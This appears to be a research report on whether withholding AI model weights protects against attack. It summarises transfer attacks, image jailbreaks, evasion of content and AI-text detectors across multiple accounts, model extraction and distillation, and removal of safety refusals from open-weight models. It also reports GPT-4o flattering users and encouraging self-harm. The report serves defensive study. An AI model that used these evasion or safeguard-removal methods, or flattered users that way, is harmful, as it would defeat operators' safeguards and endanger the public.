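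The researchers suggest that memory in the cars' software may explain part of the difference. Three of the four cars still registered a sign 60 seconds after it had disappeared, even when it had been visible for only one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are n such moments, and the attack hides the sign at each with probability p, independently of the others. It then succeeds with probability

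pⁿ.

If a car remembers the signs it has detected, an attack that hides a sign must work in every view. If it works with probability p in each of n independent views, its chance of success is pⁿ, or only 0.35 for p = 0.9 and n = 10. An attack that makes the car register a false sign has to work just once, so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 0.65 even if p is only 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative because consecutive views of a sign are not independent. In one analysis, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less once memory was included, even though the attacker had the weights.

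Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its STOP-sign recognition, and the car that the attacks fooled had it. Keeping the manufacturers' models private may also have helped, but the researchers could not measure how much because they had no access to the cars' weights. They tested only at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and did not try to make the cars register false signs, which may be the more serious threat to cars with this kind of memory.

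### Images that failed to jailbreak other models

The other important negative result concerns jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce harmful content that its safeguards should block. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models that take pictures and text. The researchers built images that would make a model answer many different harmful requests. These images worked on every model they were built against but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Building one image against eight models at once did not make it work better on others.

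The researchers then tested how similar models must be for an attack to transfer. They took four models that started from identical components and differed only in whether they had received additional training data. An image built on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. Images also became less effective as a model's training continued. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% for an ordinary image.

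Transfer became strong only when the researchers used eight close relatives of the target as surrogates. Even these attacks failed against a model built from the same starting components but trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. Their study predates the stronger methods of 2025 and 2026, though those methods are designed to make models give false descriptions, and their success does not show that they could produce jailbreaks.

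### Why transfer succeeds in some cases and fails in others

A shared encoder seems to help an attacker who wants to change what a model recognises in a picture. The model's description depends directly on the encoder's output, so an attack that controls this output can largely control the description. A jailbreak must also make the language model write a long answer that it would normally refuse. That depends on how the developer connected the encoder to the language model and trained them together, which could explain why Schaeffer and colleagues saw no benefit from a shared encoder alone.

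*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied attacks that lead software agents to ignore price limits. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on a version of CLIP, but only 39% to 52% of the time on three other encoders. This is preliminary evidence that a developer may gain some protection by training a different encoder, though the remaining success rates are too high for this to be enough on its own.

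The attacker's goal also matters. An untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, is usually easier than a targeted attack, which must produce one particular answer. A detector with two classes has only one wrong answer for each input, so the distinction disappears and the forger's task is comparatively easy. For open-ended descriptions, success is a matter of degree. GPT-4o's success rate in the table above falls from 92.5% to 54.3% when the description has to match more closely, and to 20.6% at a threshold of 0.9.

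Physical conditions add obstacles that no surrogate fully reproduces. A forger who uploads a file controls every pixel, apart from whatever processing the site applies, but a sticker on a sign has to work from many distances and angles, through an unfamiliar camera. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, heavy rain and reflected sunlight caused some attacks to fail even when the researchers had the target's weights. High success rates on uploaded pictures are therefore weak evidence of danger to cars, and failed attacks on cars don't show that social networks are safe.

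### What withholding one more model achieves

Withholding a model's weights still protects it from attacks calculated on them. In the deepfake study, attacks calculated on the target's own weights succeeded 100% of the time, while those calculated on another detector's weights succeeded 61% of the time on average. The attacker also can't test altered videos on the target, and so can't tell in advance which ones will fail.

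Withholding the weights helps less if the private model is closely related to a public one. A company may publish a model and sell a version with further training, or build its product on somebody else's release. Attackers then have a good surrogate whether or not the company publishes the final weights. The driving tests suggest that some attacks will still work after the extra training, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks can lose their effect after fairly modest changes. The company can check whether attacks transfer by building them on the public version and trying them on its own product.

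A developer should also consider how much a release would add to attacks on other people's systems, which depends on the surrogates attackers already have. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks built on a single public model fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Using both models raised this to 41%, but adding a third raised it only to 43%, and a fourth to 45%. The study describes these figures as rounded and descriptive, so the exact increases are uncertain. The small gains from the third and fourth models suggest that withholding one more general-purpose image model would do little to protect GPT-4o from this attack when attackers already have several public ones.

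The first good public model in a specialised field could make much more difference. If every existing detector for some kind of forgery is private, publishing one gives forgers a surrogate for all the others. A more robust detector may be a more useful surrogate. NTech Lab's detector needed the largest changes to fool it, and attacks built on it also transferred best. Its weights would help operators who want a stronger detector, but also forgers attacking weaker ones.

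Other developers may build products on a widely used backbone for years, and its publisher cannot require them to replace it. Before release, the publisher can test whether attacks on the backbone also work on typical systems built from it, and tell developers which vulnerabilities they would inherit. Once the backbone is public, keeping the rest of a system's weights secret gives little protection against attacks that need only the backbone.

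## What a withheld model still reveals

Transfer attacks can work without any contact with the target. But most private models answer users or act on their uploads, and attackers can learn from those responses. Withholding the weights still makes attacks slower and more expensive, to a degree that depends on how many inputs an attacker can submit and what the operator sends back.

### How many tries a forger needs

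Leibowicz and colleagues' figure of 1,000 tries, for a detector that misses one altered copy in 1,000, is an average. If every copy has the same independent chance p = 0.001 of getting through, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 1,000 tries this is 63%. If the operator allows only 50 tries, it falls to about 5%.

The operator can only limit tries per account, and a forger may have several accounts. At 50 tries each, twenty accounts restore the 1,000 tries and the 63% chance, and sixty raise the chance to 95%. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that resold access to the company's Claude language models through more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, enough for a million tries at the same limit.

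Independence is a strong assumption for near-copies of one picture. Suppose instead that the detector catches every copy of nine pictures in ten, but misses one copy in 100 of the tenth. It still misses one copy in 1,000 overall, but a forger who needs one particular picture to pass now has only a 10% chance, even after 1,000 tries. A forger who can use any of ten pictures has a 48% chance if they spread the same 1,000 tries evenly over all ten.

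The calculation also assumes that forgers guess blindly. They can do much better by using each answer to choose the next try.

### Searching with yes-or-no answers

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) studies attackers who see only whether a filter has flagged a picture. Such an attacker starts with a picture they want to get through, which the filter flags, and a heavily altered version that passes. The verdict changes somewhere between the two. The attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten tests locate the point to within a thousandth of the distance.

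The attacker then alters the picture in a slightly different way and checks whether a smaller change to the original now flips the verdict. After many rounds, the attacker has a picture that passes and still resembles the original.

About half of the tests in such a search land on the flagged side, and these are the expensive ones. A social network may let a user upload thousands of harmless pictures but suspend an account after a few forbidden ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

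(all tests × basic cost) + (flagged tests × extra cost of being flagged).

To reduce the second term, they start from the version that passes and move towards the original in small steps, stopping at the first flag. This uses one flagged test instead of the halving method's about five, but it can take hundreds of harmless tests.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried both approaches on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 pictures. The ordinary attack took 225 tests, of which the detector flagged 172. The stealthier one took 311 tests, but the detector flagged only 79. Meta's published policy restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so they estimate that on a platform with similar rules the stealthier attack would use up 12 accounts and the ordinary one 25. The alterations were noticeable, with a typical limit of 32/255, but the pictures still showed the same things.

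*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. That is true if the operator connects them. If an attacker spreads 79 flags over 12 accounts, each account has only about seven, so the operator has to notice that the accounts are uploading near-copies of the same picture. Attackers are also getting better at this trade-off. Earlier stealthy attacks concentrated on avoiding flags, while *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposes search methods that weigh the two kinds of test against each other.

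### Scores, labels and delayed action

An exact score is the most useful output for an attacker. In the linear model used earlier, a picture that is black except for one pixel at full brightness has a score equal to that pixel's weight, so an attacker can recover the whole model with 10,000 such pictures, one for each pixel. Real networks are not linear, but an attacker can estimate their gradients in a similar way, by making small changes to a picture and measuring how the score changes. Kim and colleagues needed scores for only 100 pictures in their attack on Amazon's face recognition.

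A label reveals much less than a score. Most small changes to a picture don't change its label, so the attacker learns little until the picture is close to the point where the label changes. The search described above therefore has to find that point first. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while a score with 1,000 possible values can carry about ten. An operator can also choose something in between, such as the commercial nudity detector's five-level rating.

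An operator can reveal even less by delaying its response and not saying which picture triggered it. If a platform warns an account a day after a violation, a forger who uploaded 20 pictures learns only that the detector flagged at least one of them. The forger could still learn each picture's label by uploading one at a time and waiting, but 311 tests in sequence would take over ten months. Using several accounts in parallel could shorten this. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test such a delay, so the ten-month figure is only a rough guide.

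During the delay, the platform has to leave the forbidden picture up, because removing it at once would reveal the verdict. Most of the picture's audience may have seen it before the platform takes it down. Honest users who receive an unexplained warning also cannot tell which picture to appeal over.

### Copying a model through its answers

Attackers can also use the model's answers to build a copy of it and attack the copy in private. Florian Tramèr and other researchers established this line of work in 2016 by extracting simple models from the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Where a service returned exact confidence scores, each answer gave them an equation in the unknown weights, and with enough equations they could solve for every weight. Leaving out the scores made extraction harder but did not prevent it.

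Nobody has a comparable method for a whole modern language model, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer. The last step of such a model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W. The result is a much longer list, with a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W · g(prompt),

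where g stands for the rest of the model. However long the lists are, they are all combinations of the same h columns of W. The researchers collected lists for many random prompts and counted how many were independent of one another. The count stopped growing at h, which revealed the width of the model. The same lists also gave them W, apart from an unknown h-by-h matrix that the answers cannot settle.

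No commercial service displayed the full list of scores. OpenAI's service showed probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers could reconstruct the rest by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five. Recovering the final layer cost $4 for OpenAI's older model ada and $12 for babbage. For one version of GPT-3.5, they found only the width, for $200, and estimated that recovering the layer would cost about $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services afterwards. The researchers see no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for what they recovered.

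Imitating a model's behaviour is often easier than recovering its weights, and may be all an attacker needs. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copies of two commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. The outputs used to train the copies cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Cohere's model was easier to imitate, probably because both it and its copy were built on BERT, a public language model. Cohere had published the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and this revealed that the model was based on BERT.

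Companies and governments are now in dispute over imitation on a much larger scale through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Хакер's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed another 151 million requests, made over three months, to Alibaba. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

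### Detectors of generated text

To attack a withheld model, an attacker only needs a copy that makes similar mistakes. In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) built such copies of two commercial detectors of machine-written text, Sapling and Scribbr.

The researchers first tried to identify the public language model behind each detector. Language models use different filler tokens to pad short texts, and a model ignores its own filler but treats another model's as ordinary text. The researchers added various fillers to a passage and checked whether the detector's score changed. Sapling's results were consistent with RoBERTa, a common public model. Scribbr's matched none of the candidates, but they used RoBERTa for it anyway.

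They then sent each detector 2,000 texts from each collection they wanted to attack, and trained RoBERTa to reproduce the detector's labels. At Sapling this cost about $10 per collection. Scribbr had no paid API, so they automated its free web page. Both services also returned scores, but the researchers trained the copies only on the labels.

Meng and colleagues could compute gradients through the copied detector, but a word cannot change by a small amount as a pixel can. They therefore trained a rewriting model that gives a probability to every possible word, and fed the copy an average of the words' numerical representations, weighted by these probabilities. This average can change smoothly, so the gradient can pass through it to the rewriting model. The training also penalised changes to the wording and meaning.

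| Detector | Texts | Machine-written texts that passed before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling | Answers to questions | 0% | 44.8% |
| Sapling | Encyclopedia introductions | 2.6% | 57.8% |
| Scribbr | Answers to questions | 1.8% | 78.5% |
| Scribbr | Academic writing | 0.8% | 65.8% |

The rewritten texts read somewhat less well than the originals, and the researchers chose collections on which the detectors had been relatively accurate. Scribbr has since adopted stronger detectors. The query requirements are likely to outlast these results. An older attack, which queries the detector separately for every text, needed 500 to 700 queries per text, or at least 50,000 for 100 texts. GradEscape needs its 2,000 queries only once. After that, anyone with the rewriting model can use it without contacting the detector.

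### Models inside products: NeuralHash

A developer can also give a model away without meaning to publish it. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded them to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash, running on the user's device, would reduce each picture to a string of 96 bits, its hash. Similar pictures were supposed to have the same hash, so Apple could compare each picture's hash with those of known images.

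Apple designed the system to reveal very little. It encrypted the list of known hashes, and the device could not tell whether a picture had matched. Apple would learn of matches only after an account had about 30 of them, and staff would then review the pictures. But the network had to run on the device, and Apple had already included it in its software. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted the network and published instructions for running it on an ordinary computer. Other people soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash.

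Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second, private hash on its servers would catch false matches. That second check could protect innocent users, but it could not catch someone evading the first, because a picture that fails to match on the device is never checked again. Anyone who has the network can evade NeuralHash by altering a picture until its hash changes. Lukas Struppek and other researchers showed in 2022 that slight changes calculated from the gradient could do this, and so could some ordinary edits. Apple had already postponed the plan after objections from privacy advocates, and abandoned it in December 2022.

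Encryption and obfuscation can delay extraction, but a device needs a model's weights in usable form to run it. A developer who ships a model to millions of customers should plan as if attackers will have white-box access to it.

### Countermeasures and what they cost honest users

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries for each item, and less well against extraction. At 50 queries per account, an attacker needs 40 accounts to make the 2,000 queries for GradEscape, and only has to make them once. A newsroom with several hundred pictures to check runs into the same limit every day. To apply a limit across accounts, the operator has to keep and compare everyone's queries. Carlini and colleagues considered this defence for language models and warn that pooling queries this way poses serious privacy risks.

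Coarser outputs take away information that some customers use. For example, a fact-checker who gets only "fake" or "real" from an image detector cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one. Removing the option to make chosen tokens more likely is the simplest way to stop the theft of a final layer, but developers use that option to keep a model's output in a required form. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers use that option or see probabilities, but not both in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

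Developers of language models have also withheld their models' reasoning, the working that precedes an answer, because it is valuable for training imitations. They show customers a summary or nothing. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Withholding the reasoning also prevents customers from using it to check how the model reached its answer.

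An operator can also weaken an attack by altering inputs before they reach the model. Meng and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every text before detection, both in training and in use. In their tests, this kept the evasion rate below 20% on one collection of texts and, with one exception, below 10% on three others. But the detector also wrongly flagged more human-written texts, which would lead a school using it to accuse far more honest students. The share wrongly flagged rose from 0.6% to 10% for answers to questions and from 14.8% to 64.3% for news articles.

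Providers can monitor for patterns across queries instead of restricting each one. Anthropic searches for repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It has also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because impostors often used those routes. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence, from Anthropic's own measurements, that new measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. Copiers can also spread their requests over several providers, or buy records of other people's conversations, which checks on the copiers' own accounts will not reveal.

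The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* cites Anthropic's claim of a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, fewer than 1,000 in every million honest requests would be flagged, though the number could still approach that. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that the company now charges for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated probing expensive. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. Customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without being able to tell.

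If the weights do leak, the operator can replace the model, but a version retrained in the ordinary way tends to share the old one's weaknesses. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) train versions to differ. They add synthetic images unrelated to the task to a class's training data, using different images for each version. Each model then learns different irrelevant features, so input changes that exploit one model's features are less likely to work on another. The researchers train 50 candidates and, after each leak, deploy the one that best resists attacks built on all the leaked versions together.

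On CIFAR-10, attacks built on a single version fooled another version 19% of the time on average. Protection weakened as more versions leaked. The eighth version failed 75.2% of the time against an attacker who had the first seven, or 22.5% with an added filter meant to catch attacks built on the old versions. The method depends on the operator noticing each leak, and it does not stop an attacker from starting over with queries to the new version.

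The replacement model is almost as accurate for honest users as the original. It averaged 91.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.1% for the original, and was slightly more accurate than the original on pictures of skin cancer. The main burden on the operator is computing time. Ding and colleagues took roughly 50 to 90 times as long to train the 50 candidates as to train one ordinary model. The synthetic-image detector took 42 hours to train, so 50 candidates would need at least 2,100 hours, or nearly three months, on a single graphics card. An operator who waits for a leak before training the candidates must either keep the compromised detector running in the meantime or leave users without one.

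## Removing the safeguards of a published model

The operator of a leaked detector can replace it, but people who want to exploit a language model or an image generator need only the copy they have, which they can alter.

Developers build some safeguards into a language model's weights. After the model's initial training on text, they adjust the weights further so that it refuses harmful requests. Other safeguards are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Whoever runs a published model decides whether to run those programs too, so users can trivially disable them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Removing refusals takes a little more work, but anyone who has the weights can do it by adjusting them again.

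### What removal costs

Removing a published model's safeguards has become cheap. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The software's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards of Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads are not the same as users, but Hugging Face's listings also show rapid growth. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the site listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

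An altered model is dangerous only if it is still competent. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, therefore looked for the most harmful version of each model that kept most of its ability. If W stands for the published weights and A(W) for the weights after an attack A, they estimated

max H(A(W)), over attacks A with U(A(W)) ≥ 0.9 × U(W).

H is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests, and U is its accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers tried nine kinds of attack, each with many settings, on 21 open-weight models. Every model reached an H of at least 0.74. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but larger models did not seem to resist attack better. Under one attack, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights reached an H of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with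 8 billion.

The condition on U makes a large difference. Without it, the version of one model that looked most harmful had lost most of its knowledge, with accuracy down from 59% to 18%. That version would have complied with almost any request, but its answers would have been little use to a criminal. Even with the condition, H measures only what a model writes, so a high score does not mean that anyone could carry out the instructions.

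Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. In the same experiments, further training on harmless text made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company that trains an open model further on its own documents should therefore retest whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### How this differs from a jailbreak

Hosted models are vulnerable too. According to WXXI News, users have got harmful answers from popular chatbots by phrasing their requests as poems. But a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, and the provider can see the conversation. The provider can close the account, add a filter against the new method, or replace the model for everyone. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

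OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model it released later that year. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month.

Skill also matters less with an open model, because one competent person can alter it permanently and share the result with people who have no technical knowledge. A jailbreaker, by contrast, may have to find new wording each time the provider responds to a jailbreak. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

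### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact, so an attacker only has to make the model willing to use it. A developer could instead prevent the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology relevant to weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered that biology out of the text for some of the models.

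The filter first searched each document for words on a list. More than 90% of documents passed, and the rest were flagged. In one version, a small classifier then screened some of the flagged documents to select which to keep. A stricter version discarded every flagged document, including many harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models on questions about subjects such as virology, which are harmless but close to dangerous knowledge. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version without listed options. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

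They then retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had left out, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas outside testers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred adjustments. But the attack used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training, so it does not show what a more determined attacker could teach the models.

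A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When the researchers gave filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the text.

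O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right text may not need the model. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the hard part is knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices. The same may be true of models, in which case filtering would still make a model less useful to an attacker with a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

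OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology. One possible reason is that halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove the subject altogether. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter may matter, but developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

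Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of technical knowledge. It has not produced lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can easily relearn. Computer security is an even harder case, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

### Training a model to resist modification

Adversarial training, the main defence against adversarial examples, has a counterpart meant to make safeguards harder to remove by retraining. The developer simulates an attacker retraining the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. One of the best-known methods is TAR ("Tampering Attack Resistance").

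Hossain and colleagues tested a protected version of Llama 3 that TAR's inventors had published, and the highest harmfulness score they could reach was 0.12 lower than for the ordinary version. But even before any attack, the protected model's accuracy on the general test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers.

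They also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack, which adjusted the weights at most 64 times and used training data that was only 2% harmful. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. With either of the two defences tuned this way, every model scored 0.82 or higher against the full-strength version of the attack. Such defences might therefore protect a company that retrains a model carelessly, but they do little against someone who means to remove the safeguards.

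Developers of these defences often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best of them lasted only several hundred adjustments when other researchers attacked them. Many proposed defences against adversarial examples failed in the same way. Developers usually train the model against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can choose one outside that range.

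### Testing a deliberately misused version

A developer who cannot prevent modification can still find out how dangerous a modified model would be. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's risk framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

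Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in computer security, where it practised on 264 challenges.

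Testing only the published version of a model is not enough. In one evaluation, the released model scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored higher than the human experts.

The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below the High threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two did about equally well on average, and gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. In computer security it never beat o3, and the extra training barely helped. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without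 hints.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached High capability, and the company published the weights. OpenAI had an interest in this outcome, but it also reported several reasons to doubt its measurements. For example, it did not retrain the competing open models, so attackers may already have had something better than its comparison suggests, and the added risk may be smaller than it estimated. The risk may also be larger, because the researchers gave the model fairly simple tools and did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

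Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with existing models, which is that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one were only slightly more capable than the last. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds beyond existing models.

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, apart from OpenAI's, whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful as a test before release.

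### Publishing weights in a protected form

Some researchers have tried to let people run a model on their own computers without giving them its weights in usable form. The developer could keep a few layers on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, at least in small models, and the split model has to exchange data with the server for every token it generates. The developer could instead tie the model to particular secure hardware, but this hardware is specialised and may be too expensive for small developers. A third option is to encrypt the weights so that the model computes on encrypted data. According to Casper and colleagues, this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion.

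Other schemes transform the weights into different numbers that produce nearly the same outputs. Their inventors have often claimed security without defining it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, supply definitions in the style of cryptography, as games that an attacker tries to win. Let W be the original weights and W′ the protected version. A scheme prevents weight recovery if, for every efficient attacker A,

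Pr[A(W′) ≈ W] ≤ ε,

where ε is now a negligible probability and ≈ means equal to within a small error. The table shows this game and two more demanding ones.

| Security property | What the attacker receives | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| No weight recovery | The protected weights | By reconstructing the original weights |
| No efficient use | The protected weights and an input | By producing the model's output with less computation than the protected version needs |
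| Indistinguishability | Two sets of original weights, and the protected version of one of them | By telling which set it came from, more reliably than by guessing |

Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme with either of the last two properties also has the first, provided that recovering the weights takes little computation. An attacker who can recover the original weights can run them at full speed or compare them with the two candidates, so one efficient recovery method defeats all three kinds of security.

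Yang and colleagues found a way to recover the weights protected by TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme that protects a large part of a language model's weights. The scheme also makes the model up to eight times slower, so that the developer can offer a slow free version and a fast authorised one. Its inventors claimed that nobody could feasibly retrain the protected model. Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights in six models, with each recovered weight within 1% of its true value. The largest model had 13 billion weights in total. The recovery took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics card, at an estimated cost of $0.22. Switching to a better scheme would not have helped a developer who had already published a model this way, because the copies protected by TaylorMLP would still be in circulation.

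A scheme that met all three definitions might still allow misuse, because none of the games tests whether an attacker can retrain the protected model, or add to it, until it answers harmful requests. The definitions mainly protect the developer's property. A developer worried about misuse would need a fourth game that tests what an attacker can make the model do.

A developer can also train a model to work properly only when the user supplies a secret key. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) proposes a method of this kind, but makes no cryptographic claims for it and states that it fails against someone who has the weights and a small amount of labelled data. The method may help control access to a hosted model, but not to a published one.

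### What a developer would need before relying on these measures

Before counting a safeguard in favour of release, a developer needs to know how much it would cost to remove. The number of adjustments an attack needs is a poor guide, because adjustments are cheap. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, which would cost roughly $100 if each card rents for $3 an hour. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million, or 10,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because retraining a larger model would cost more, but the tests of data filtering used far less money than OpenAI assumed an attacker would have. Suitable training text may be harder to obtain than computing power, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

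People other than the safeguard's inventors should test it, and they should be free to combine attacks. *Deep Ignorance* combined retraining with supplied documents. Each attack alone had failed against at least one defence, but the combination succeeded. The safeguard also has to leave the model good enough to use. Otherwise people will choose a less protected model, and the developer may drop the safeguard to compete.

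Published weights will also face attacks that nobody has yet invented. The provider of a hosted model can respond to a new attack when it appears, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to allow for it in advance. If a deliberately misused version is just below a dangerous level, better tools may later raise it above that level. The developer therefore needs a safety margin, but no study has established how large it should be.

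On the evidence so far, a developer should assume that anyone who wants to misuse a published model will run it without refusals or filters. Refusals and filters still help ordinary users, most of whom have no reason to remove them. Filtering the training data counts as some protection if the developer has tried to restore the missing knowledge and failed. The decision to publish should depend mainly on what the most capable misused version of the model can do. If that version is too dangerous, the developer has no proven way to make the weights safe to publish and should offer the model only as a hosted service.

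## What publication gives to reproduction and outside testing

Offering a model only as a hosted service keeps people from modifying it but also limits what outsiders can check. They may want to confirm the developer's reported accuracy, try the model on new data, look for bias against particular groups, measure its robustness or learn how the developer trained it. The table shows which of these checks each kind of release allows.

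| What outsiders have | Reported accuracy | New data and bias | Robustness | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper | Only by rebuilding the model from the description | Only on the rebuilt model | Only on the rebuilt model | They can read about it |
| A paper and code | By retraining, if they have the data and computing power | On their retrained version | Full tests of the method, on their retrained version | They can read and run it |
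| Query access | Yes, for the version in service that day | Yes, if they have suitable data | They can find failures but cannot rule them out | No |
| Weights | Yes, for the exact model | Yes, if they have suitable data | Full tests of the exact model | Only with the code and data as well, and then only in part |

### A paper without code: Google's breast-screening model

In 2020, Google researchers led by Scott Mayer McKinney reported in *Nature* that their system detected breast cancer in mammograms better than radiologists in some settings. They published neither the code nor the trained model.

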